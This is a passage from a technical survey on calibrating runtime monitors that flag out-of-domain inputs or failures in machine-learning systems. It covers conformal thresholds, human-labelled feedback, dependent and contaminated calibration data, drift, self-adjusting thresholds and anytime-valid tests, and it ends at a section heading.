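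They prove that detection isn't learnable when every pair of in-domain and out-of-domain distributions is permitted, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose in-domain inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Half of all inputs are out-of-domain, and they all fall in one of the ten intervals 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. Someone who knew the interval would flag everything in it and get only 5% of all inputs wrong, which are the in-domain inputs that fall there.

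An algorithm given only in-domain data can't identify the interval. If it flags three of the ten intervals, it raises a false alarm on 30% of in-domain inputs and, averaged over the ten possibilities, misses 70% of out-of-domain inputs. It therefore gets 50% of all inputs wrong on average, however many intervals it flags and however much in-domain data it has.

Ruling out overlap isn't always enough either. For monitors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger negative result and disprove a conjecture from the earlier work. Their result covers accepted regions of any shape and holds even if the number of samples needed can vary without limit between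 distributions. The difficulty is that any finite set of in-domain samples is compatible with infinitely many out-of-domain distributions, including some that lie between the samples.

Detection becomes learnable if in-domain and out-of-domain inputs are always more than a known distance apart. The monitor can then accept every point within that distance of a fitting record and flag everything else. No out-of-domain input can lie in the accepted region, so the missed-detection rate is zero from the start, while the false-alarm rate falls as new records fill the gaps. If the designer also knows a limit on the diameter of the in-domain region, they can say in advance how many records are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions that don't overlap and whose density changes smoothly.

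With this monitor, the assumed distance fixes the size of the region, and held-out in-domain data can only measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose the distance is 1, and 12% of held-out inputs are farther than that from every fitting record. Enlarging the radius to 1.4 might reduce false alarms to 5%, but an out-of-domain input at a distance of 1.2 would then pass. The designer needs more fitting records instead. In-domain data also can't show that the assumed gap exists, so that assumption has to come from knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

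Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. But their positive results cover some practical cases, such as images that differ clearly from the in-domain ones in both content and style.

### Calibrating on labelled unsafe cases

Designers sometimes have examples of the inputs they most want to catch, such as recordings of sensor faults. They can then apply the threshold rule to these examples, with a limit beta on the probability of missing a new one. For n labelled cases:

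1. Compute their scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compute k = ⌊β(n + 1)⌋, rounding down.
3. Flag every input that scores at least as high as the kth smallest.

With 99 labelled cases and a beta of 5%, k is 5. By the ranking argument, the monitor then misses a new case of the same kind with probability at most 5/100. A beta of 5% requires at least 19 cases, or 59 if the guarantee must also hold with a delta of 5%, the same minimums as for false alarms.

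*A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification* (Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues, 2024) uses the scaling method from control engineering in a similar way. The user picks one of two image classes as critical, and the method limits the error on that class to a chosen level. The researchers report good overall control of false negatives on several benchmarks.

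A threshold calibrated this way no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate. In the example with normally distributed scores and an out-of-domain mean of 3, an alpha of 5% requires a threshold of at least 1.64 and a beta of 5% requires one of at most 1.36, so no threshold satisfies both. At 1.36 the false-alarm rate is about 9%, and the designer has to accept that rate, relax beta or find a better score. If the out-of-domain mean were 4, any threshold between 1.64 and 2.36 would meet both limits.

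The guarantee, like a measured detection rate, covers only unsafe inputs that arise in the same way as the labelled ones. If the labelled set contains several kinds of unsafe input, the limit applies to all of them together, not to each kind separately. Suppose 80% of unsafe inputs are foggy images and 20% are images from faulty cameras. A monitor that catches every foggy image but misses a quarter of the images from faulty cameras has an overall missed-detection rate of 5%.

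### Unlabelled data with a known share of novel inputs

A designer may also have data that contain out-of-domain inputs without knowing which ones they are. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. New samples include some species that weren't in the training data, and scientists may know roughly how many to expect.

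Their algorithm needs a clean set of in-domain inputs, a mixed set of unlabelled inputs, and the share π of novel inputs in the mixed set. (They write alpha for this share.) It works as follows:

1. Score both sets with a detector built from clean data.
2. For each candidate threshold, find the share F₀ of clean inputs and the share Fₘ of mixed inputs that score at or below it.
3. Estimate the missed-detection rate as [Fₘ − (1 − π)F₀] / π.
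4. Choose the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most a target q.

Suppose the mixed set has 1,000 inputs, of which 10% are novel, and a candidate threshold accepts 860 of them. The same threshold accepts 95% of the clean set, so it should accept about 855 of the 900 in-domain inputs in the mixed set. The other five or so accepted inputs must be novel. The monitor therefore misses about 5 of the 100 novel inputs, or 5%, and this estimate doesn't require knowing which inputs are novel.

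Small sampling errors have a large effect on this estimate. If the threshold had accepted 94% of the clean set instead of 95%, the estimated missed-detection rate would have been 14%. At 96% it would have been −4%, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues therefore allow a margin ε for sampling error, and prove that the missed-detection rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if each set has more than

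½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − π)/π]²

inputs. The table shows what this requires for a missed-detection rate of at most 10%, with q, ε and delta all set to 5%.

| Share of novel inputs | Inputs required in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

The theorem assumes independent draws and continuous scores. It also assumes that future novel inputs follow the same distribution as those in the mixed set, although their share may change. The guarantee doesn't cover a new insect species that appears only after calibration.

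If the designer knows only an upper limit on the share, the guarantee still holds as long as novel inputs don't tend to score lower than in-domain ones. But overestimating the share can force the monitor to flag many more in-domain inputs. If the designer in the example assumed a share of 20% instead of 10%, the estimated missed-detection rate at the same threshold would be 50%. To bring it down to 5%, the monitor would have to flag at least 90% of in-domain inputs, even with unlimited data.

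The scores can't determine the true share of novel inputs without further assumptions. If a share of 10% fits the data, every higher share fits too, because some ordinary inputs could be counted as novel.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm with Isolation Forest, a detector that gives higher scores to inputs that a few random splits can separate from the rest. On artificial data, they varied the size of each set from 100 to 10,000 and the share of novel inputs from 1% to 50%, aiming to detect 95% of novel inputs. The algorithm often missed this target when the sets or the share were small, but it generally reached the target when both were larger. It did so with far fewer inputs than the theorem requires.

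On six standard classification data sets, with some classes treated as novel, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the data set and the share of novel inputs. The detection rate was close to 95% on the two largest data sets. Overestimating the share by 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points and the false-alarm rate by up to 24.6 points. The method can therefore secure detection even with a poor detector, but the monitor may then flag most ordinary inputs.

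### Human labels after deployment

Out-of-domain inputs eventually turn up in operation, and people can label them. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to update the threshold while the system runs, keeping the "false positive rate" below 5%. In their paper, "positive" means in-domain, so this rate is the share of out-of-domain inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts, not the rate of false alarms.

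At first, the system flags every input and sends it to a human expert. After each new label, it estimates the missed-detection rate at every candidate threshold and adds a margin for sampling error. It then uses the highest threshold at which the total is at most beta. Once the monitor begins to accept inputs, the expert still checks a random 20% of them, because otherwise missed out-of-domain inputs would go unnoticed. Each miss found this way counts five times in the estimate, to account for the unchecked 80%.

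The margin has to hold for all thresholds and all times at once, since the system analyzes the data repeatedly and changes its threshold as it goes. The proof also has to account for dependence between the labels, because earlier results determine which inputs the expert sees.

The experiments used a smaller margin than the theorem's. The researchers considered the theorem's constants too pessimistic and chose new ones by simulating coin tosses, so that the observed failure rate was below 5%. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the experiments' delta of 20%, the theorem's margin takes about 17,000 labelled out-of-domain inputs to fall to 5 percentage points, while the simulated margin takes about 354.

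The table shows how long the system took on artificial scores with a beta of 5%, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the point after which the missed-detection rate stayed within one percentage point of the limit, meaning the monitor was hardly stricter than necessary.

| Out-of-domain share of inputs | Inputs before the monitor accepts any | Inputs until within one point of the limit |
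|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

The expert has to label every input until the monitor accepts its first one. This may be practical for brain scans, the example Vishwakarma and colleagues use, but nobody could label a collision-avoidance network's inputs once a second during flight.

The false-alarm rate again depends on the score. For the artificial scores in these experiments, even the best threshold with a missed-detection rate of 5% flags about 11% of in-domain inputs.

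*Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) bounds the same error but also retrains the score on the labelled inputs. The margin must be slightly larger to cover every score used along the way, so the monitor takes longer to accept its first input. But it later accepted more in-domain images than any fixed score tested could at the same missed-detection limit. When both methods started from a common score based on the classifier's outputs, the improvement was over 40% towards the end.

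Both guarantees assume that the out-of-domain distribution stays the same. A change in the in-domain distribution doesn't affect them. The reverse holds for a false-alarm guarantee. When Yamada and colleagues switched to out-of-domain images that looked more like the in-domain ones, the missed-detection rate exceeded the limit until the system had collected enough new labels. In one such test, the rate at first exceeded the limit by more with the retrained score than with a fixed one, because the retrained score had specialised in the old images. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct.

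### A detection guarantee with only in-domain data

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims a guarantee on detection that requires no out-of-domain data. The monitor tracks an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in a simulated environment. Five neural networks learn to reconstruct the agent's next state from its current one. A large reconstruction error suggests that the environment has changed since training, for example that gravity is stronger.

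The monitor's threshold is claimed to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ, where δ is the error level. It is set by sorting the reconstruction errors from the training environment in ascending order and taking the one a fraction δ of the way up the list. The monitor raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above this threshold.

With a single network and a δ of 5%, the threshold would be lower than about 95% of in-domain errors, so the monitor would flag about 95% of in-domain transitions. It would detect at least as large a share of out-of-domain transitions if their errors tend to be larger. But a monitor that flagged 95% of all transitions at random would also detect about 95% of the out-of-domain ones. If five networks must all agree before the monitor flags a transition, it flags between about 75% and 95% of in-domain transitions, and its detection rate for out-of-domain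 transitions can also fall below 95%.

The calibration therefore fixes how often the monitor flags in-domain transitions but doesn't bound how often it misses out-of-domain ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-alarm rate, but they offer no proof of the detection rate.

Their experiments don't test it either. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments, half unchanged and half with altered physics or disturbed actions. They report only AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once and so doesn't measure the error rate at the calibrated threshold. The overall values, between 76% and 88%, were better than those of the four other detectors they tested, which is evidence for the score.

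### In-domain inputs that the system gets wrong

A monitor that caught every out-of-domain input would still miss some of the system's mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch wrong predictions, whatever kind of input causes them. They call inputs a model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope".

One of their examples is a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. It is right for 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones, and 55.2% of those brightened further. Suppose the system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 of the most brightened ones, and a perfect out-of-domain detector rejects every brightened image. The detector catches 448 errors, 88% of the total, but it also discards 552 correct predictions and misses the 63 errors on original images.

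Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate such a perfect detector. They paired each of three in-domain image collections with nine out-of-domain sets: three with new kinds of objects, three with altered images, and three with images containing small changes designed to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios.

When the out-of-domain images showed new kinds of objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios. It typically missed a larger share with the other two types of out-of-domain images. It never discarded a correct prediction on new kinds of objects, since the network has no correct label for them, but it discarded many correct predictions on altered images.

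They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or out-of-domain images. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but wasn't the best at catching out-of-domain images. A designer who chose a monitor by its out-of-domain detection rate could therefore pick one that catches fewer of the network's errors.

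Another experiment tested whether the boxes should cover training images that the network misclassifies. Leaving these images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. The network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but such images are often outliers and can stretch a box considerably.

Later studies use this distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which compares ways of choosing thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is in-domain. Dario and colleagues do the same for aircraft landing, and note that many out-of-domain detectors can also be used to catch errors.

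*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines an in-scope input as one for which the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its output has been shown to rely on. A monitor can check for these features during a landing, when the correct answer isn't available. But their presence doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

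A monitor is easier to calibrate for in-domain errors than for out-of-domain inputs, because a labelled in-domain set already contains a representative sample of those errors. If the CIFAR-10 network is wrong on 630 of 10,000 held-out images, the designer can apply the rule for labelled unsafe cases to those 630. For a beta of 5%, k is 31, so the monitor flags every image that scores at least as high as the error with the 31st-lowest score. It misses a new in-domain error with probability at most 31/631, or 4.9%. If the score doesn't separate errors from correct predictions, the monitor will also flag about 95% of the correct ones.

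## When inputs are dependent, contaminated or changing

The guarantee limits only how often an out-of-domain monitor flags in-domain inputs. It can therefore depend on new inputs resembling the calibration data, even though the monitor is meant to detect inputs that don't. A flagged input is either one of the few in-domain inputs with a very high score or an input from outside the domain.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor that protects an AI agent for scheduling machine maintenance by looking for tampered sensor readings. Tampering breaks exchangeability, and the monitor uses that break as the signal to detect, whereas earlier work treated it as a problem to repair.

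The guarantee fails when ordinary inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data. This can happen when inputs depend on each other, the calibration set contains undetected out-of-domain items, or ordinary conditions have changed since calibration.

### Many frames from few runs

Consecutive video frames from one drive show nearly the same road, so 10,000 frames from 20 drives contain much less information than 10,000 independent frames. In the extreme case, all 500 frames of a drive have the same score. For an alpha of 1%, the threshold is the 9,901st smallest of the 10,000 scores, which belongs to the highest-scoring drive. A new drive scores higher than all 20 with probability 1/21, and all its frames then trigger alarms. The false-alarm rate therefore averages 4.8%, nearly five times the limit, and recording more frames per drive would not reduce it.

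Frames from one drive are usually only partly alike. A standard formula from survey sampling converts n such frames into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of frames per drive, and r is the correlation between two frames of the same drive in whether they score above the threshold. With 500 frames per drive, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 196 independent ones if r is 0.1, and about 40 if r is 0.5. At an alpha of 5%, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate across calibration sets is then roughly 1.5 or 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 from the Beta distribution for 10,000 independent frames.

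### One score per run

The remedy is to treat each run as a single data point:

1. Split the data by run, so that all inputs from a run go into the same set.
2. Give each calibration run the highest score of any of its inputs.
3. Apply the threshold rule to these run scores.

With 20 calibration runs and an alpha of 5%, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. A new in-domain run then triggers at least one alarm with probability at most 1/21. The inputs within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. Run lengths must be exchangeable too, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. The calibration set now needs at least 19 runs, or 59 for a delta of 5%.

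This guarantee is much stricter than one for single inputs. A monitor that flags 5% of in-domain frames raises an average of 25 alarms in a 500-frame run, whereas this one raises none in at least 95% of runs. It therefore needs a higher threshold, and a single noisy frame in a calibration run can push that threshold up further.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a run score that is less sensitive than the highest score. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts the effects of its actions, and several networks estimate each next state. Strong disagreement between the networks indicates that the situation is out-of-domain. The score of a run is a high quantile of its disagreement values, such as the value that only 5% of them exceed. With that choice, the monitor flags at most 5% of the steps in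 a new in-domain run, with probability at least 1 − alpha. Setting the 5% to zero gives the highest score again.

In a simulation of a simple car, Seo and colleagues also moved the calibrated threshold up and down by 0.3. Raising it reduced the share of unsafe states that their safety monitor correctly identified from 95% to 43%. Lowering it made the monitor more cautious and reduced the share of safe states it correctly identified from 93% to 85%.

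### Bands around trajectories

A constant threshold doesn't suit a score that rises and falls during an ordinary run. A robot arm's score may be low while the arm moves through open space towards an object and higher while it grasps the object. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp would miss an unusual score during the approach.

Two recent robot monitors use a threshold that changes over time: *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026). They warn of failing runs, so successful runs take the place of in-domain data. Both divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group, about 30% of the runs, gives the average score at each time t and a width profile, which is the largest deviation from that average at time t once runs with extreme deviations are left out. The other 70% fix a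 single scale factor q, and the threshold is

threshold(t) = average(t) + q × width(t)

For each run in the second group, the designer divides the run's deviation from the average by the width at each time and uses the largest result as the run's score. Applying the threshold rule to these scores gives q. The method has the same structure as calibrating an accepted region, because the first group determines the band's shape and the second determines its size.

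Suppose a run has three time steps, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and widths of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. A calibration run with scores of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.45 has standardised deviations of 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so its run score is 2.5. If the rule selects this run, the thresholds are 0.225, 0.8 and 0.45.

Park and colleagues compared the band with a constant calibrated threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't. Both methods scored about 85% on OpenVLA, a robot-control model. On another, π0, the band scored 89% and the constant threshold 73%. They also tested their monitor on tasks missing from the calibration data. As they acknowledge, exchangeability holds only approximately for those tasks, so the false-alarm limit is also approximate.

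Calibrating a separate threshold for each time step, instead of using the band, doesn't control the false-alarm rate for the whole run. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent steps, 99.4% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. The steps of a real run are not independent, so the actual figure is lower. In Liu and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, separate thresholds gave much earlier warnings than the band, but their balanced accuracy was 62%, compared with 74% for the band.

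Combining monitors can also push the false-alarm rate above the limit. The *ReAP* system has one monitor for the current camera image and another for the predicted result of the next action, and it raises an alarm if either monitor does. If each has a false-alarm probability of at most alpha, the combined probability can be as high as twice alpha. In one test with an alpha of 15%, the two monitors raised false alarms in 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and the combined system raised them in 21, or 28%. A designer can calibrate each monitor at half of alpha, or take the larger of the two standardised deviations as a single score and calibrate that.

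Two details of the *ReAP* calibration rule out an exact guarantee. Liu and colleagues use the ordinary quantile without the correction for the new run, and they say this gives no finite-sample guarantee. Their best-performing band also measures time as a fraction of the whole run. A run's length is unknown until it ends, so the deployed monitor divides by the average length of the calibration runs, whereas calibration used each run's own length. Calibration and deployment scores therefore come from slightly different formulas. Using one reference length for both would remove this difference.

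### Alarms that cause more alarms

The monitor in *ConfGuard* has another source of dependence, because its decisions affect its later scores. A neural network uses sensor readings from the last 30 cycles to estimate how many cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor therefore compares each new estimate with the engine's recent estimates, adjusted for the time that has passed, and flags it if it is too high or too low.

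Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable. The monitor also adds an estimate to its history only if the estimate passes the check. If it flags a correct estimate, it compares the next one with an outdated history, so one false alarm can lead to a series of them.

Arunkumar and colleagues first calibrated the thresholds as if the windows were exchangeable and had all passed the check. They then calibrated over whole engine histories, as follows:

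1. Keep the relative sizes of the thresholds from the first calibration, and multiply them all by a common factor of 1 or more.
2. For each candidate factor, run the complete monitor on every calibration engine, and record the share of the engine's windows that it flags.
3. Add up these shares, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration engines plus 1.
4. Choose the smallest factor for which the result is at most alpha.

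The added 1 represents a new engine in the worst case, where the monitor flags all its windows. With 50 calibration engines and an alpha of 5%, the average share of windows flagged on those engines can therefore be at most 3.1%. A larger factor occasionally leads to more alarms, because an extra estimate in the history changes all later comparisons. The procedure therefore uses, for each engine, the highest share flagged at the factor being tested or any larger one.

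They tested both calibrations on 10,196 untampered windows from 100 simulated engines, with a limit of 5%. For the second calibration, they chose the factor on half of the engines and applied it to the other half.

| Estimates in the history | Windows flagged, calibrated by window | Windows flagged, calibrated by engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

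The thresholds had to rise by 40% to 44% to meet the limit when the history contained only five estimates. The original thresholds already met it with 30 estimates, probably because one missing estimate matters less in a longer history.

The guarantee limits the average share of windows flagged per engine, so individual engines can exceed the limit. With a history of five, the engine at the 90th percentile had a third of its windows flagged before the second calibration and 8.4% after it. Each half had only 50 engines, which was too few for a limit of 1%, so the procedure returned a monitor that never raises an alarm.

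Wider thresholds make tampering easier. In simulated fleets observed until failure, calibrating by engine reduced the average false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance without being detected rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

Arunkumar and colleagues also calibrated on one kind of simulated fleet and deployed the monitor on another, whose operating conditions switched back and forth. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.0% over ten repetitions but reached 6.1% in one. The guarantee doesn't cover a different kind of fleet, so the average stayed below the limit by luck.

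### Out-of-domain items in the calibration set

Calibration data often come from ordinary operation, and nobody may have checked every record. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study a calibration set with n₀ in-domain inputs and n₁ hidden outliers. They prove that the false-alarm probability is at most

α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

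where F is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the threshold. A useful detector gives most outliers high scores, so F is usually smaller than 1 − α. The false-alarm rate then falls below alpha, and the monitor misses more out-of-domain inputs instead.

Suppose 5 of 199 calibration inputs are outliers that score higher than every in-domain input. For an alpha of 5%, the threshold is still the 10th largest score, but this is now the 5th largest in-domain score, so the false-alarm probability falls from 5% to 5/195, or 2.6%. With 20 such outliers, the threshold is the 10th largest outlier score. The monitor then hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it misses a new outlier of the same kind with probability 11/21, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. Contamination is therefore most harmful when the share of outliers exceeds alpha.

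The false-alarm rate can rise above alpha if the hidden outliers tend to have low scores. But F cannot exceed 1, which limits the increase. If all 20 outliers score lower than every in-domain input, the false-alarm probability is 10/180, or 5.6%.

Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image benchmarks, with CIFAR-10 photographs as in-domain data and a false-alarm limit of 1%. They contaminated the fitting and calibration sets equally and compared two ways of cleaning the calibration set. One removes as many of the highest-scoring inputs as there are outliers, without checking them. The other removes only the outliers that people confirm when labeling the 50 highest-scoring inputs. The table shows false-alarm rates averaged over the six benchmarks.

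| Share of outliers | No cleaning | Highest scores removed | Confirmed outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Removing the highest scores without checking them breaks the guarantee, because some belong to ordinary inputs and removing those makes the threshold too low. When labels were used to check which scores to remove, the monitor stayed within the error limit and detected 1.17 times as many outliers as without cleaning at 1% contamination, and 1.79 times as many at 5%. A calibration set with no outliers would have given 1.17 and 1.96 times as many.

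Labelling 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on the clean ones was useless, since 50 scores are too few for an α of 1%. Labelling the highest-scoring inputs works better because their scores determine the threshold. The proof requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), so 50 labels and an α of 1% need a calibration set of at least 4,999 inputs. The false-alarm probability then exceeds α by at most about 1/n₀ if the remaining outliers tend to have high scores.

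### Ordinary conditions that change

The false-alarm rate can change even if no new kind of input appears. Suppose a car's monitor flags 20% of ordinary night images and 3.3% of ordinary day images. If 10% of the calibration images are night images, the overall rate is 5%. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the rate doubles to 10%.

If the designer knows the new proportions, they can reweight the calibration data. In this example, each night image would get a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 2/3. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* develops this method for prediction sets. But the designer often doesn't know what has changed, or by how much.

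Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, measured how far a real change in the inputs can move the false-alarm rate. The ATLAS particle detector at CERN records collisions in runs, divided into blocks that typically last one minute, and physicists must decide which blocks are good enough to analyse. Wang trained a classifier to recognise blocks with detector faults, using artificial faults inserted into real data from 2015 and 2016, and set its threshold with the conformal rule on fault-free blocks for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

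When the classifier and threshold came from earlier runs of the same year, the false-alarm rate on later runs was 1.0% overall but ranged from 0.1% to 3.1% across eight test periods. A single run caused most of the excess in the worst period. In one version of the classifier, 79 of that run's 140 fault-free blocks exceeded the threshold, compared with 26 in the period's 29 other runs combined. Because blocks in a run are strongly related, Wang computed confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

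With a classifier and threshold from 2015, the false-alarm rate in 2016 was 2.5%, and between 2.9% and 6.0% when each block contained fewer recorded collisions. With the threshold reset to give exactly 1% false alarms on the 2016 data, the 2015 classifier still detected 38% of the faulty blocks, compared with 43% for one trained within the same year. The threshold therefore needed replacing more than the classifier did. When Wang trained and calibrated on only the most recent runs, four were enough to keep the false-alarm rate between 0.7% and 1.1%, although the classifier detected more faults with a longer history.

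Another remedy is to use a score that is less sensitive to harmless changes. Three simpler methods compared each block with an average over earlier runs and had false-alarm rates between 9% and 19%. Trigger settings and beam conditions differ between runs, so a typical fault-free block deviated from other runs several times more than chance would explain. It deviated from the rest of its own run by close to the amount expected from chance. Comparing blocks within a run reduced the false-alarm rate to about 1%.

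But comparing blocks within a run can't detect a fault that affects the whole run, because every block has the same fault. In one run that had been certified as good, all 2.35 million collisions that Wang read carried an error flag from one of the detector's calorimeters.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A monitor can also recalibrate itself continuously. After each input, it updates its threshold q by

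new q = q + η(e − α)

where e is 1 if the input triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η is a step size. With an alpha of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each accepted input lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore stays level when exactly one input in ten triggers an alarm. A well-known method of this kind, adaptive conformal inference, applies the same update to the significance level instead of the threshold.

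*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) explains the guarantee by adding up the threshold updates. The number of alarms over any period, minus the number expected at rate alpha, equals the change in the threshold divided by η. As long as the threshold stays within fixed limits, the long-run alarm rate must therefore approach alpha for any sequence of inputs, exchangeable or not.

The guarantee covers all alarms, though, not only false ones. If 30% of inputs became out-of-domain, a monitor with an alpha of 10% would still meet its target alarm rate exactly in the long run, but it could flag at most a third of the out-of-domain inputs.

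A slow fault can go undetected in the same way. Suppose ordinary scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault suddenly raises them all by 2. With the settings above, the monitor raises 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms before the threshold has risen by 2 and the alarm rate is back at 10%, although the fault persists. If the fault instead raises the scores by 0.001 per input, the alarm rate settles at 10% + 0.001/0.05 = 12%, no matter how large the fault becomes. After 8,000 inputs, the scores have risen by eight standard deviations. In a simulated fault of that size, Atarmla found that the alarm rate, averaged over a moving window, never rose above 14%.

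*ConfGuard* has a similar weakness because it compares each estimate with recent ones that passed. In one test, an attacker kept every change small enough to pass, and the history gradually followed the false readings. The attacker could eventually trigger unnecessary maintenance in 64% of healthy windows. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that no choice of alpha prevents this, and that the monitor needs a reference the attacker can't influence.

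Operators can recover some of the lost sensitivity by using the correct standard deviation for the alarm rate. The threshold's corrections make the rate vary much less than it would if alarms were independent. In Atarmla's example, its standard deviation over 800 inputs is 0.4 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives 1.1. Atarmla compared two second-stage detectors that monitored the alarm rate for slow drifts, one based on each standard deviation. Neither flagged any fault-free run. When a drift raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, the detector with the correct standard deviation always caught it, and the one with the binomial value never did.

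Some faults remain undetectable if the monitor has to tolerate drift. Suppose ordinary scores may drift up or down by as much as v per input. If they drift down by v per input while a fault pushes them up by 2v, the result looks exactly like ordinary upward drift of v. Any method that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below alpha for that ordinary drift will therefore detect this fault with probability at most alpha. This is the worst case, and the fault may be easy to detect if ordinary scores are steady. But if the designer can't rule out the downward drift, more data or a better algorithm won't help. The designer can only reduce how much drift the monitor must tolerate, for example by limiting how far the threshold may move before someone investigates.

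### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

Calibration by run limits the probability of any false alarm during a run, but it needs a collection of comparable runs. An anytime-valid test can limit the same probability without comparable runs. It accumulates evidence as the run proceeds, and the limit holds however long the run lasts and whenever someone checks the result.

The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that conditions are normal. Suppose that under normal conditions an input triggers a monitor with probability at most 5%, whatever happened before it. The test starts with a balance of 1, multiplies it by 2.9 after each alarm, and multiplies it by 0.9 after each accepted input. If the alarm probability is exactly 5%, the average factor is

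0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

so the balance doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the balance ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For an alpha of 5%, the test declares a change when the balance reaches 20. Three alarms at the very start are enough, since 2.9³ is 24.4.

An isolated alarm has little effect, because about ten accepted inputs cancel it out. But a long quiet period makes this test slow to react. After 50 accepted inputs the balance is only 0.005, and it takes eight alarms in a row to bring it up to 20. With smaller bets, the balance shrinks less during quiet periods but grows more slowly after a change.

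"Whatever happened before it" is a strong condition. If frames resemble each other, one false alarm makes the next more likely, so the balance can grow under normal conditions and an anytime-valid test can exceed its stated error probability. An unlucky calibration set can also push the monitor's alarm probability above 5%. The designer would have to set the monitor's threshold so that the chance of this is at most delta, then add delta to the test's own error probability.

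*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by testing a hypothesis that needs no calibration set. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that must not increase on average from one step to the next. If this condition holds everywhere, the certificate limits the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. A certificate learned from data may stop being valid when the system behaves differently from its training data. At each step, the test multiplies its balance by 1 + λ × (change in the certificate's value), where λ is the size of the bet and is chosen from the observations so far.

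If the certificate is valid, the expected change is zero or negative given everything that has happened so far, so the average factor is at most 1 even when successive states are closely related. The probability of any false alarm during a run is then at most alpha. Cao and colleagues emphasise that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe. Atarmla's limit on detecting slow faults also applies to anytime-valid tests if their hypothesis of normal conditions includes drift.

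## Choosing alpha and reading it correctly

Every calibration rule so far takes alpha as given. The designer has to choose it based on the consequences of each error, how often the monitor makes a decision, how rare out-of-domain inputs are, and how much calibration data there is. Hennhöfer and colleagues tie alpha to the consequences of acting on a false alarm. A false alarm takes effort to investigate, and people who see too many stop trusting the monitor.

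### From a rate to a number of alarms

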